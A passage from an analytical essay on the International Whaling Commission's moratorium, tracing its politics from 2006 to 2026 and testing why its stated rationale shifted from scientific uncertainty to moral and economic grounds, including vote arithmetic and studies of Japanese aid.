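The sponsors had widened their own reasons too. In 1982 the whaling countries argued mainly about stocks and the lack of scientific advice. In the declaration, the sponsors also cited food security, poverty and coastal livelihoods, and warned that protecting whales "for emotional reasons" would set a bad precedent for other fisheries. In 2001 Morimoto had already told the Commission that whales and their relatives ate three to five times as much marine life as people caught for food. He warned that ignoring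 this could undermine efforts to manage the world's fisheries.

Opponents disputed the declaration's standing. Iceland had rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and some opponents did not recognise it as a member entitled to vote. Without its vote the count would have been 32 to 32. The Animal Welfare Institute (2006), a campaign group, reported that many countries thought the declaration illegal because it was not in the form of a resolution, and pointed out that it was not binding. Morishita answers that the opposing governments had for years treated their own narrowly passed, non-binding resolutions as the Commission's policy. He is right, and the point applies to both sides' resolutions.

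At the next meeting, in Anchorage in May 2007, the other side regained its majority. Governments adopted Resolution 2007-4 by 37 votes to 4, IISD reports. The change was smaller than that margin suggests, since 29 governments voted against a South Atlantic sanctuary at the same meeting. The Commission's chair, William Hogarth, sent the resolution's full text to the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and it appears in *Statement by Dr. William T. Hogarth, Chairman International Whaling Commission* (Hogarth, 2007).

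In it, governments affirm that the moratorium remains in place and that "the reasons for the moratorium are still relevant", but they do not state those reasons. The only obstacle they name is that the Commission "has not yet completed the necessary measures to regulate commercial whaling". The official case for the ban in 2007 therefore still rested on unfinished regulation and did not mention cruelty or the morality of killing whales. Yet the Commission had planned no formal work on that regulation since the previous June.

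The resolution also asked governments not to seek weaker trade protection for whales while the moratorium lasted. CITES bans commercial trade in species on its strictest list, which included most large whales. In 1997 and 2000 Japan had proposed moving Antarctic minkes to a less strict list. According to Morishita, officials at the CITES secretariat concluded in 2000 that the minkes did not meet the biological criteria for the strictest list. They recommended refusing the move anyway, because the whaling moratorium was in force. The International Whaling Commission had by then instructed its staff to tell CITES that the management scheme was unfinished. In 2007 governments added that weaker trade rules could harm the moratorium, so each ban had become a reason for keeping the other, regardless of how many minkes there were.

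Hogarth told the CITES members that talks on the scheme were at an impasse. The Commission had agreed to hold a special meeting about its future, and he hoped the discussion would include the scheme.

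## 2008 to 2026: the moratorium defended on broader grounds

The special meeting that Hogarth had announced took place near London in March 2008. More than two years of talks followed, many of them in small closed groups. Governments gave up on finishing the inspection scheme item by item and sought a temporary deal on how many whales the whaling countries could kill.

### The compromise of 2010

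In April 2010 the Commission's chair, Cristian Maquieira of Chile, and his deputy, Anthony Liverpool of Antigua and Barbuda, published the bargain as a draft decision. Paragraph 10(e) would have stayed in the Schedule, but for ten years Norway would have stopped hunting under its objection, Iceland under its reservation and Japan under its research permits, and all three would have accepted catch limits from the Commission. The draft also provided for international observers and tracking devices, and would have barred any other country from starting commercial whaling. Japan, whose research plan called for killing about 850 Antarctic minkes a year, could have killed 400 a year for the first five seasons and 200 a year for the next five.

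These numbers came mostly from negotiation, not from the Catch Limit Algorithm, which scientists had built so that governments would not have to bargain over each stock. In 2010 negotiators on both sides were prepared to keep bargaining for another decade. By then, their disagreement was clearly not due to the lack of a scientific method.

The talks collapsed in June at the annual meeting in Agadir, Morocco, after two days of secret sessions. Liverpool, the acting chair, said that "fundamental positions remained very much apart" (Taipei Times, 2010). Monica Medina, the chief American delegate, called it an impasse. The hardest issue was Antarctic whaling. Japan would take fewer whales there but would not agree to stop, while Australia and many Latin American and European governments wanted the hunt to end.

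Campaign groups welcomed the collapse of the Agadir talks because the ban stayed in place, although whalers would go on killing thousands of whales a year without any limit from the Commission. Anyone who cared only about the number of whales killed in the next ten years had reason to be disappointed, unlike those who thought commercial whaling wrong or expected any legal quota to grow. The American delegate Will Martin had made a similar objection to the Irish plan in 1997, saying it would legitimise what Norway and Japan were doing. Campaigners also wanted fewer whales killed, so their reaction to Agadir is good evidence that they valued keeping the ban more.

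### Britain's change of position

Britain came to oppose whaling in stages. Its delegation asked only for a pause in 1981, and John Gummer still had conditions for a resumption in 1992. The UK Government's later policy opposes all whaling except subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, which leaves it little to gain from bargaining over catch numbers. In October 2026 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs repeated Britain's call on the remaining whaling countries to stop.

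Britain had made better killing methods a condition for allowing whaling. Methods improved over the same years, but Britain concluded that nobody can kill a whale humanely at sea, which amounts to withdrawing the condition. This comes close to rationale drift within one government, because a fault that whalers could once correct had become a reason never to let them hunt.

A British official could fairly answer that the government had learned more about how whales die. If one whale in five does not die at once even in Norway's hunt, a person may conclude that whaling still causes too much suffering despite the progress. The exception for indigenous hunters is harder to justify on welfare grounds, since a whale killed for subsistence may die as slowly as one killed for sale. The policy makes sense only if a community's need for the meat can outweigh the suffering.

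### What the Court meant by an evolving treaty

On 31 May 2010, before the Agadir meeting, Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic. New Zealand later filed a declaration of intervention under a rule that lets any party to a treaty give the Court its own reading of that treaty.

In March 2014 the Court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. The judges accepted that the hunt could broadly count as scientific research. But Article VIII covers only killing "for purposes of" research, so they asked whether the scale of the hunt was reasonable for the programme's aims. Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods and could not properly explain its sample sizes. It had also kept its target of about 850 minkes while catching as few as 103 in a season. The hunt therefore did not qualify for the exemption, and Japan had broken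 paragraph 10(e) and the sanctuary clause. The judges did not need to decide why the moratorium existed or whether its reasons still held.

The judges called the convention "an evolving instrument", a phrase that opponents of whaling can quote, but they meant something fairly narrow by it. The Schedule is part of the treaty and the Commission can amend it, so the binding rules change over time while the articles stay the same. The judges also thought that Australia and New Zealand had overstated the legal weight of resolutions that Japan had not supported.

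A majority that wants to write a broader purpose into the law therefore needs either three quarters of the votes, as it had for the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, or a resolution that the whaling side also supports. Passing resolutions over that side's opposition, even repeatedly, achieves little.

Japan cancelled the permits. At the end of 2015 it began a new Antarctic research hunt with a target of 333 minkes a year.

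### The Florianópolis Declaration

In September 2018 the Commission met in Florianópolis, Brazil, and adopted a declaration, proposed by Brazil, on its role in the twenty-first century. The vote was 40 to 27 with four abstentions, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The majority agreed that the Commission's role includes restoring whale populations to their "pre-industrial levels", and reaffirmed the moratorium in that context. According to a summary by Humane Society International, another campaign group, they also declared that commercial whaling is no longer economically necessary and rejected the killing of whales for research.

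In 2007 the majority had named only one obstacle to lifting the ban, the unfinished rules for regulating whaling. No method of calculating catches and no inspector could satisfy the reasons given in 2018. Under the Revised Management Procedure a hunted stock settles at about three quarters of its original size, and any regular catch would keep it below the full number. A strict reading of the aim of restoring pre-industrial numbers therefore rules out sustainable whaling. A government could still read the aim loosely, as a reason to wait until a stock has recovered and then allow a small hunt.

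The economic reason fits awkwardly with the treaty. Article V requires the Commission to consider the interests of the whaling industry and its customers, but not whether anyone needs the industry, a test that few luxury food trades would pass.

The declaration is the clearest official evidence of drift in the record, but it is not binding, and because 27 governments voted against it, it carries little weight in interpreting the treaty. Some of the 40 governments that voted for it had also held these views from the beginning. Australia's reasons already went well beyond the state of the stocks in 1979, so in 2018 it was voting for views it already held.

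At the same meeting, governments amended the Schedule to renew the rules for indigenous subsistence hunts (IISD, 2018). The Commission could still approve catch limits above zero by a three-quarters majority, as long as the hunting was not for profit.

Japan had come with the opposite proposal, the package that lost by 27 votes to 41. According to Humane Society International, Japan first wanted a simple majority to be enough to set catch limits, and then a mechanism for passing limits by that majority. The group objected that the convention itself requires a three-quarters majority, which was a sound legal point, since changing the rule would have meant changing the treaty. The group also argued that "some degree of recovery alone cannot be seen as a sensible trigger" for whaling to resume. Spain and Sweden had described the moratorium as a pause while scientists filled gaps in knowledge,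 and this position would surprise a government that had voted on that understanding. Paragraph 10(e) does not contradict the group's position, because it names no level of recovery that would end the ban.

### Japan leaves

After the vote, Japan's vice minister for fisheries said that his country would have to reassess its membership if the Commission kept refusing to allow science-based commercial whaling. In December the Japanese government gave notice of its withdrawal, saying that states with different views could no longer coexist in the Commission. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers went to sea the next day.

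Japanese whalers now hunt only in Japan's territorial waters and its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 miles from the coast. When Japan left the treaty, it could no longer rely on Article VIII for a research hunt in the Antarctic, and it ended that hunt. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* called the withdrawal regrettable and urged Japan to return. It also repeated that Australia was "resolutely opposed" to commercial and so-called scientific whaling in all forms, which meant Australia would never vote for what Japan wanted from the commission.

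The result resembles the Irish compromise of 1997, with whaling along the coast and none in the Antarctic, but it lacks the close monitoring that Michael Canny had included. The Commission had refused that exchange for two decades. When it happened, Antarctic whaling ended, but the Commission lost its say over coastal whaling, apart from any influence it may have on Japan, now an observer.

### The procedure in national hands

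The three countries that still hunt commercially all use versions of the Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never applied. Each country decides for itself how cautious to be. In 2006, Norway was using the 52nd percentile of the possible catches instead of the Commission's 41st. For the invented Stock B, whose ten equally likely histories gave catches from 0 to 900, the Commission's setting gives a catch of 90 whales and Norway's gives 150.

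Japan's RMP Team also chose the least cautious of its three settings for the 2019 sei whale limit. Iceland follows the advice of its state marine research institute and of NAMMCO, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, which the region's whaling countries founded in 1992. *Vill hætta veiðum en græna ljós Bjarna gildi* (Olgeirsson, 2026) reports that the two bodies advised catching no more than 150 fin whales and 168 minkes in 2026. They had cut both figures by 20 per cent as a precaution, because the calculation did not yet include the latest counts. The institute did what the International Whaling Commission's scientists had intended, which was to lower the limit when information was out of date.

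So national use of the procedure has not been reckless. But the simulations showed that its safety depends on the setting and on honest catch figures, and the Commission controls neither. At its 2024 meeting in Lima, governments passed a European Union resolution on legal obligations in commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, the EU was responding to a "recent and significant expansion" of whaling by Japan, which had added fin whales to its quota that year, and to "less conservative" catch levels in Norway and Iceland. Norway voted against the resolution, Iceland abstained and Japan had no vote. The resolution bound none of the three countries.

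The complaint about conservative levels is odd coming from opponents of all whaling, who were criticising the whalers for departing from a standard they had themselves declined to put into force.

### Hobart, 2026

The Commission held its 70th meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, which has never hunted whales commercially, brought a draft resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. The draft included a path towards renewed commercial whaling (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Grenada, which was not among the sponsors, withdrew it on the last day. OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition.

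Antigua and Barbuda had withdrawn similar drafts in 2022 and 2024, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026). Because no vote took place, nobody knows exactly how many governments would have supported the 2026 version. The 37 to 12 vote in Lima suggests that it would have lost. Even if it had passed, it would have been a recommendation and would not have changed paragraph 10(e).

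Opponents of the draft gave reasons very different from those of 1982. A petition with 5,585 signatures asked Antigua's prime minister to withdraw the draft, and Martha Watkins Gilkes, one of the organisers, told him that visitors, sailors and yacht owners chose the island for its healthy oceans. Stephen Morgan, the British minister, condemned the cruelty of whaling. Norway insisted that whales must in principle be available for use, a position that, like the others, does not depend on how many minkes there are.

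The South Atlantic sanctuary failed again, falling four votes short of three quarters, taz reports, after missing by one in 2024. Greenpeace complained that Finland and Luxembourg, both supporters, had not come to Hobart. The three-quarters rule protects the moratorium from governments that want to end it, but it has also kept the majority from writing its wider aims into binding rules since 1994.

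Governments did adopt the Hobart Declaration, which marks the treaty's eightieth anniversary. According to Kämmerer (2026), in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, the chair drafted it, and the German campaign group Pro Wildlife classed it as symbolic and took a neutral position on it. The group had advised governments to reject the sustainable-use draft. Pro Wildlife, which attended to defend the moratorium, evidently did not expect the Declaration to strengthen or weaken the ban much.

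The governments' wider aims also have gaps. The moratorium covers only the large whales, and according to Greenpeace, whalers and fishermen kill more than 100,000 dolphins and small whales a year in targeted hunts. Switzerland brought a resolution against such hunts to Hobart but withdrew it before negotiations on the text began, without a clear explanation. If the moratorium's settled purpose were to prevent cruelty or protect intelligent animals, extending it to dolphins would be an obvious next step.

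Most of what governments agreed at the meeting concerned other threats to whales, such as ship collisions, strandings and the fish trade, whose nets drown small porpoises and dolphins. Britain, which had chaired the Commission's Conservation Committee for two years, reported that the number of active plans to protect particular populations had doubled to ten. This work does not depend on the moratorium, but it gives governments with no interest in whaling a reason to stay in the Commission, and it makes the Commission look less and less like the regulator of an industry.

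### Iceland's bill

Iceland's government announced on 9 September 2026 that it would submit a bill in February 2027 with "a permanent ban on whaling" (The Straits Times, *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026). The industries minister, Hanna Katrín Friðriksson, told the Icelandic news site Vísir that she was thinking mainly of animal welfare and the country's trade (*Tollum hótað vegna hvalveiða sem verða bannaðar*). She said there was no market for the products, nobody had hunted in the summer of 2025 although a licence was in force, and nobody had hunted minkes in 2026. Vísir's sources spoke of American and European threats of tariffs on Icelandic goods, but she said she had only heard such talk and could not confirm it.

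In April she had called whaling unsustainable "in a wider sense", meaning the lack of a market, the conflict it causes and Iceland's standing abroad. She was not claiming that the hunt endangers the stock, and she accepted that the scientists' advice concerns how much hunting the stocks can bear. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which rates the extinction risk of species, lists fin whales as vulnerable worldwide but of "least concern" in the North Atlantic, where Iceland hunts them.

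Supporters of a ban have sometimes made scientific arguments that scientists reject. An earlier bill, in 2023, came with a note on the importance of whales to the marine ecosystem. Hafrannsóknastofnun (2023), the marine research institute, told parliament that several of the note's claims did not match current knowledge, though it agreed that whales can play an important part. The bill failed. The government later invited comments on a report about whaling law and received 383, many of them in favour of ending whaling on grounds of welfare, biodiversity and ethics (Samráðsgátt, *Skýrsla starfshóps um lagaumgjörð hvalveiða*, 2025).

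The new bill may fail too. Hvalur, the last company still whaling, employs about 150 people in the season and had caught 85 fin whales by mid-September. Its head, Kristján Loftsson, said every earlier attempt at a ban "ended in nothing", The Straits Times' *Iceland's last whaling company shrugs off threat of permanent ban* reports. In a poll, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. The governing coalition has a majority, but none of the members of parliament on a cross-party panel in Vísir's *Enginn andvígur hvalveiðum* said they were against whaling, and those from the coalition were mostly undecided. In Vísir's *Grafalvarlegt að banna heila atvinnugrein*, the union leader Vilhjálmur Birgisson argued that Icelanders should decide how to use their own waters if the science shows the hunt to be sustainable.

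The law on livelihood and property is another obstacle. Hvalur's five-year licence renews by a year every year, so it never runs out. The minister expects to need a transition period before the ban takes full effect. According to Vísir's *Óttast að umræðan muni dragast fram á sumar*, official advisers thought any compensation could hardly cover more than the licence's remaining term.

Iceland's plan is not rationale drift, even though its reasons are much the same as those that now sustain the moratorium. The government is proposing a new ban, stating its actual reasons and asking parliament to vote on them. It has no earlier promise of a review to account for. The ban needs only an ordinary majority, and no rule requires Icelandic legislators to base their decision on scientific findings.

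### What whales gained and what the Commission lost

In the 1960s whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 1998/99 Norway's hunt and Japan's Antarctic hunt together took about 1,000. Fabienne McLellan, the director of OceanCare, sees the recovery of at least some populations as proof that the moratorium worked.

That overstates the moratorium's effect. The Commission had already protected the most endangered species and cut its catch limits steeply before the 1982 vote. The Revised Management Procedure would also have set a limit of zero for depleted stocks. The moratorium's contribution was to stop the hunting of stocks that could still be caught legally, including sperm whales, for which the scientists never produced a method for setting catch limits.

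The Soviet figures are a better argument for the moratorium. Soviet fleets killed protected right and blue whales during legal hunts, so legally protecting those species was not enough as long as the fleets sailed. The Soviet Union had objected to the moratorium and was legally free to continue, yet it stopped commercial whaling in 1987. Pressure and poor profits were probably major reasons, but a general ban made the pressure easier to apply.

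It is harder to say whether whales also gained from the ban continuing after 1994. If governments had put the procedure into force, whalers would probably have taken more Antarctic minkes than Japan's research fleet did. Off Norway, they might have taken far fewer than Norwegian whalers did, if Justin Cooke's lower estimate of the stock was right. No stock seems to have suffered serious harm from the three national hunts since then, and fin whales in the North Atlantic are doing well.

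The harm to the Commission is clearer. It has no say in any commercial catch limit, and it appoints no observers to the whaling boats. Some of this would have happened without the change of reasons, because Norway's 1982 objection exempted it from the moratorium whatever the other governments said. Japan, by contrast, had given up its objection and stayed for three decades while the Commission turned down its requests. It left within months of the majority declaring that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. If Iceland's parliament passes the bill, Norway will be the only member still hunting whales commercially.

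## Why the reasons changed: four explanations tested on the whaling record

When the moratorium passed in 1982, most of its supporters cited scientific uncertainty. By 2018 a majority of the Commission was calling commercial whaling unnecessary. Writers on the dispute give four explanations for the change, and each implies different evidence in the records.

| Explanation | What to expect in the records |
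|---|---|
| Values changed, and governments followed | The same governments give reasons about stocks early on and moral reasons later |
| Governments had moral reasons from the start, but the treaty pushed them to argue from science | Moral reasons appear before 1982, mostly where no rule demands scientific findings |
| Governments distrusted whalers, with good cause | Supporters ask for inspection before 1982 and are willing to lift the ban once it works |
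| Campaign groups and governments gained from the dispute | Both turn down deals that would have saved whales |

More than one of these can be true, because the 25 governments that voted for the ban had different histories.

### Changing values

D'Amato and Chopra give the fullest account of a change in values. They divide governments' treatment of whales into six stages. At first whales were a free resource for anyone who could catch them. Regulation began when whalers saw that they were ruining one another's profits, and conservation began when they started to think about the industry's long-term supply. Under protection, governments cared about the survival of the whales themselves but still let whalers hunt plentiful species. Preservation rules out hunting, however many whales there are. In the final stage, entitlement, whales have a right to life that people recognise rather than grant.

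D'Amato and Chopra date the preservation stage from the 1982 vote, and in 1991 they thought the entitlement stage was beginning. They accept that a moratorium cannot give whales a right to life, since the word implies that hunting may resume. In their view, whales gain that right when the moratorium becomes permanent. They see that change as moral progress, though a whaling country would call it a broken promise.

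They also claim that this history has legal force. States create customary international law when they follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and custom can bind a state that has signed no treaty on the subject. This claim is harder to apply to the governments that kept objecting. In 2014 the International Court of Justice gave little legal weight to resolutions that Japan had not supported.

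Dewey (2007) claims in *Calling off the Hunt*, published by Michigan State University's law college, that the United States, Britain and Australia now support the moratorium because they believe whales have a right to life, and no longer because stocks need time to recover. This overstates the change, because Dewey also reports that opponents of whaling still doubted whether some stocks had recovered and feared that pollution and warming had made whales more vulnerable. A right to life would also forbid the Alaskan bowhead hunt, which the United States defends.

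These governments reject killing whales for profit. Morishita thinks even that distinction is arbitrary. Japan repeatedly asked for a small number of minkes for four coastal towns, and governments refused because the meat would be sold. He points out that shops in Anchorage sell tourists expensive carvings made from the baleen of bowheads that indigenous hunters have killed.

Brazil is the clearest case of a government that changed its mind. It voted against the moratorium in 1982, supported it two years later, and enforced it by presidential decree from January 1986. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, counted how often each member sided with Japan between 1991 and 2006. Brazil never did so on more than 13 per cent of the proposals in a year. In 2018 it wrote the Florianópolis Declaration. We can't tell from the voting figures whether Brazilians' values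 changed or only their government's view of a small industry.

Few other governments changed sides so visibly in the years that Dippel covers. Over the whole period, Britain sided with Japan on four of 163 proposals and the United States on two, and none of the 25 members that received no foreign aid moved from one bloc to the other. Any conversion among the richer countries had therefore mostly happened by 1991. After that, the opposition grew mainly because new members joined, many of them European, and a majority's reasons can change in this way even if few existing members change theirs. India had joined a decade earlier, and its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the Commission that it had done so only to help save the whale.

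Attitudes outside the Commission changed. In 1973, according to *Almost Saving Whales*, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization helped Indonesia to modernise and expand its whaling, and it is hard to imagine any UN body doing so now. But D'Amato and Chopra call their stages "inexorable", and Antigua and Barbuda is a counterexample. In 1982 its delegate told the Commission that humane treatment was the overriding concern. The country sided with Japan on 15 per cent of proposals in 1995 and on all of them in 1997, and in 2026 it submitted the draft resolution on the sustainable use of whales.

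### Moral reasons in scientific terms

Because Article V requires scientific findings, a government that wanted to end whaling for moral reasons had a reason to argue from catch data when it asked for a zero catch limit, and to make its moral case on other occasions.

Morishita, who thinks the moratorium was only ever a pause, gives some of the best support for this view. He writes that in 1982, "as well as at present", the anti-whaling governments and campaign groups argued for a permanent prohibition. He means this as a criticism, because the moratorium's text never made the ban permanent. But if they wanted a permanent ban at the time of the vote, their reasons have not changed since. His statement also seems to conflict with his claim that campaigners later invented the idea of the moratorium as a moral verdict.

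The documents largely fit the expected pattern. Australia gave its moral reasons in 1979 as a statement of national policy. The binding clause of 1982 mentions only stocks and scientific advice, while the broad aims of 2018 appear in a non-binding declaration. The exception is the Southern Ocean Sanctuary of 1994, which Article V did not prevent once governments had the votes. The need to win over hesitant governments probably did as much as the treaty to keep the 1982 debate on science.

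Philip Hammond described this habit in his 1993 resignation letter, which Morishita prints in full. He wrote that some commissioners had used "selective quotations out of context" from his committee's report to justify refusing the catch-limit procedure on "scientific" grounds. He was angry and named nobody, but he had chaired the committee they were quoting.

The idea that governments were hiding an objection to all commercial whaling does not fit Britain. In 1981 its delegation told the Commission that other countries had "a legitimate commercial interest in whaling" and that governments might lift the ban if stocks and killing methods allowed. A government hiding such an objection would be unlikely to volunteer the first remark. Sweden and Spain also spoke of a pause. Hidden objections are a better explanation than changing values for Australia, New Zealand and the Seychelles, which all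 gave moral reasons in 1979, but a worse one for Britain.

### Distrust of the whalers

Demands for outside inspection are much older than the moratorium. According to D'Amato and Chopra, Norway, a whaling country, proposed in 1955 that the Commission appoint international observers to every factory ship, because governments were enforcing the rules poorly. That was 27 years before the vote on paragraph 10(e). Members adopted an observer scheme in 1963 but did not put it into practice until the 1971/72 season.

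The economics of whaling are another reason for distrust. A company that has paid for its ships will keep using them as long as the catch covers the running costs, even if whales have become so scarce that nobody would build a new ship. Scarcity may also raise the price of whale products. D'Amato and Chopra conclude that whalers who have invested in a fleet can be expected to hunt a species to extinction, and that their own long-term interest will not restrain them. Dewey sees reason in the same history to doubt that whaling states could control a renewed commercial hunt, and the Soviet catch figures released in 1994 support that doubt.

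Hammond's letter also gives some support to governments that wanted more checks. A minority on his committee had argued that the management scheme needed more monitoring than the catch-limit procedure itself involved. Whether to require continued monitoring of the procedure's performance then became a policy question for the Commission. The minority's view qualifies his statement that the refusal had nothing to do with science.

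This shows that enforcement was a real concern before 1982. It doesn't show that enforcement was part of the stated condition, since paragraph 10(e) doesn't mention inspection, or that good inspection would have ended the ban. Sweden might well have agreed to end the ban in exchange for good inspection, as its foreign minister's remarks in 1993 suggest. The United States, or at least Congress, had ruled that out by then. The 2010 compromise included international observers, and the talks still failed. Distrust was a sincere reason for many governments to keep the ban, but it was the deciding reason for only some of them.

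### Who gains from the dispute

Morishita's own explanation is about incentives. The 2010 compromise would have cut the number of whales killed, so he argues that any government that wanted to protect whales from whalers should have accepted it, but many anti-whaling governments did not.

He blames campaign groups, which he says receive more donations and press coverage as the conflict gets worse, and governments, for which opposing whaling is "a no-cost position" at home. Compromise would have lost governments votes or at least brought them bad headlines. The dispute does them little harm unless it damages relations with Japan, Norway or Iceland, so agreeing to disagree is the sensible policy.

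The part about governments is plausible. Finland and Luxembourg missed the 2026 vote on a sanctuary they supported, which is consistent with the issue ranking low for them. Morishita offers no donation figures to support the part about campaign groups, and there is a rival explanation for what they did. *Almost Saving Whales* argues that the negotiators misread the dispute as one about numbers, in which killing half as many whales would be half a victory. For campaigners, commercial whaling was either legal or not, and any quota, however small, raised the legal limit above zero. People fighting over a holy site often refuse to divide it for similar reasons, and this can happen without anyone profiting from the fight.

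Both accounts predict that campaigners would reject the 2010 deal, so the rejection doesn't help us choose between them. The campaigners' behaviour in 1994 is more informative. Groups that depended on the conflict should have fought the catch-limit procedure, yet the International Fund for Animal Welfare defended it. Greenpeace was also willing to let it pass, but it gave up little by doing so because it thought any whaling might be decades away.

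The stalemate also benefits the whaling side. Activists on both sides attacked the 2010 plan, and *Almost Saving Whales* describes whaling as essentially a nationalised industry that survives on government subsidies. Sustainable Security's *The Complex Drivers of Japanese Whaling Policy* (2017) argues that whaling advocates use the apparently even split in the Commission to press their opponents for concessions and to call the Commission "dysfunctional", a word Morishita also uses.

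Incentives of this kind can explain why a dispute lasts, but they do much less to explain why one side shifted its arguments from whale counts to cruelty and necessity. A campaign group could have raised money with either kind of argument.

### What the three-quarters rule allows

Any of these motives can keep the moratorium in place, because just over a quarter of the voting governments need to share it. Suppose that 52 governments vote on lifting the ban, the number that voted on Japan's proposal at Ulsan in 2005. Lifting it takes 39 votes, so 14 opponents are enough to stop it. With 15 against and 37 in favour, the ban would stay.

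Suppose first that each opponent has a single objection. Five think the science is too uncertain, five think inspection is too weak, and five think whaling is cruel. The whaling countries then agree to inspectors good enough to satisfy the five who object to weak inspection. Those five change sides, and the ban ends by a vote of 42 to 10, even though the five who think whaling is cruel still object.

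Now suppose each opponent holds two of the three objections, with five governments holding each possible pair. The whaling countries accept the same inspectors at the same cost. This removes one objection for ten governments, but each still has another, so no government changes its vote.

| Objections met | Vote if each opponent has one objection | Vote if each has two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37–15, ban stays | 37–15, ban stays |
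| Inspection | 42–10, ban ends | 37–15, ban stays |
| Inspection and science | 47–5, ban ends | 42–10, ban ends |

Every opponent in the example is sincere, and nobody has invented a new reason. But the right-hand column looks like bad faith to the whaling countries, because they have met a demand and received nothing for it.

A small change to the example illustrates rationale drift. Each opposing government again has one objection, the inspectors are in place, and five governments are satisfied. If four of those five now decide that whaling is wrong for some other reason, the vote to lift the ban is 38 to 14, one short of the number needed. The ban stays even though only four of the 52 governments have changed their reasons.

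The same arithmetic applied to the original vote favours the view that the moral reasons were there all along. In 1982 governments cast 32 votes, 25 of them for the ban. Lifting it would have needed 24 votes from the same 32 governments, so nine of the original supporters could have blocked repeal indefinitely. Australia, New Zealand, the Seychelles and Antigua had put moral reasons on record by the end of the 1982 meeting. If only five more supporters had privately agreed with them, the ban would have been safe from the day it passed, without any government changing its mind.

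The ban's defenders have rarely needed the rule. Japan's side won 44 per cent of the votes at Ulsan and 40 per cent in 2018, so the ban would also have survived under a simple-majority rule. The rule matters more as a safeguard, and it protects the whaling countries too.

### Votes and aid

A vote does not show the reason for it, so several researchers have studied what influences votes. Most of their work concerns Japanese development aid.

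The accusation of vote-buying came partly from Japan itself. Karmiol (2001), in *Charges of Vote-Buying on Whaling Causes Few Waves at Home*, reported that a Japanese official said in July 2001 that the government used the promise of aid to win developing countries' support for whaling, and that an academic in Tokyo called the remarks "very honest but a little stupid". The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales* quotes a Dominican critic who said that Japan was paying his country's membership dues and one delegate's travel costs. Dominica's commissioner denied that aid had any influence and said the vote followed "a policy principle". After the 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, the Japanese government disclosed that it had given the host country 617 million yen (€4.2 million) in marine aid the year before, according to McNeill in *Japanese 'vote-buying'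 could spell a disaster for dwindling whale numbers*.

Japan's officials replied that Japan also gave aid to its opponents. Morishita, then a negotiator for the Fisheries Agency, told The Japan Times in *The price of stalemate* (2007) that aid went to more than 160 countries, including many anti-whaling ones, and had no connection with politics. Masayuki Komatsu, Japan's alternate commissioner, said in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002) that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which voted with Japan. But India has nearly ten thousand times as many people, so by his figures St Vincent received about fifty times as much per head. Neither comparison settles whether aid bought votes, because small islands tend to receive a lot of aid per head from all donors. A better test is whether aid changes when a country's vote does.

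Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, compared the votes of 26 developing countries between 1999 and 2004 with the aid they received from Japan. After accounting for development needs and economic ties, they found that countries that voted with Japan received significantly more aid. Dippel is unconvinced by this and a similar study. Both covered only Japanese aid, so they could not show whether other donors treated the same countries the same way. When Dippel repeated the calculations and allowed for lasting differences between recipients, such as size or a long friendship with Japan, the results disappeared.

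Dippel's own study covers aid from 1982 to 2006 and votes from 1991, when the available records begin. It counts a country as part of the whaling bloc in any year when it sided with Japan on more than three quarters of the proposals. It then makes three comparisons at once: between a country's aid before and after it joins the bloc, between that country and others that did not join, and between Japan and three donors on the other side, the United States, Britain and France. The last comparison is the most useful for separating the effect of votes from other causes of aid. If a country received more aid because it had suffered a hurricane or opened up to the world, all four donors would probably have given more. If only Japan gave more, votes are a likelier cause.

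Japanese aid to a country did not rise in the years before it joined the bloc. It was about $9 per inhabitant higher a year after the country joined and about $18 higher from the second year, a large increase compared with Japan's average of $7 per head across all developing countries. The other donors' aid to the same countries fell by similar amounts, but the fall had begun three or four years before the countries changed sides. After allowing for that earlier decline, Dippel could not distinguish the drop after joining from its continuation. Countries that were losing Western aid may have been readier to side with Japan. Dippel found no sign that the three Western donors rewarded countries for voting with them.

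The estimates depend heavily on four small Caribbean states, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, and St Kitts and Nevis, where even modest aid is large per head. Closer relations over fishing might also explain both the aid and the votes, without any bargain. Even so, the timing makes this the best evidence that Japan rewarded votes.

Dippel argues that Japan would have reason to pay for votes that could not lift the ban, because a simple majority is enough for smaller victories such as the 2006 declaration. The same votes could also block new sanctuaries. Dippel gives the majority needed to lift the ban as two thirds, but it is three quarters.

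None of this explains why the ban's defenders changed their reasons, since Japanese aid won votes for the whaling side. But the aid does make votes a poor measure of what people in a country believe. Dippel mentions a World Wildlife Fund poll suggesting that most governments in the whaling bloc had little public support on the issue. Britain reportedly persuaded many countries to join on the opposing side, though apparently not with aid.

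### Whether a change of reasons is legitimate

Babcock, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that values should decide whether whaling resumes. *Why Changing Norms is a More Just Solution* (Babcock 2013) responds to a proposal in *Nature* for a global market in whale shares. The Commission would set sustainable catches and distribute shares in them, which conservationists could buy and retire. Such a market might well save whales, but Babcock rejects it because she thinks it wrong to kill whales under any circumstances, even to save a greater number. On that view, no count of whales could ever have been the right test for resuming the hunt, and a society that comes to see this should stop applying the test. D'Amato and Chopra compare the change with the extension of equal rights to women and minorities. Similarly, if a parliament had promised to reconsider a ban on cruelty and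 then concluded that cruelty was wrong, few people would hold it to the promise.

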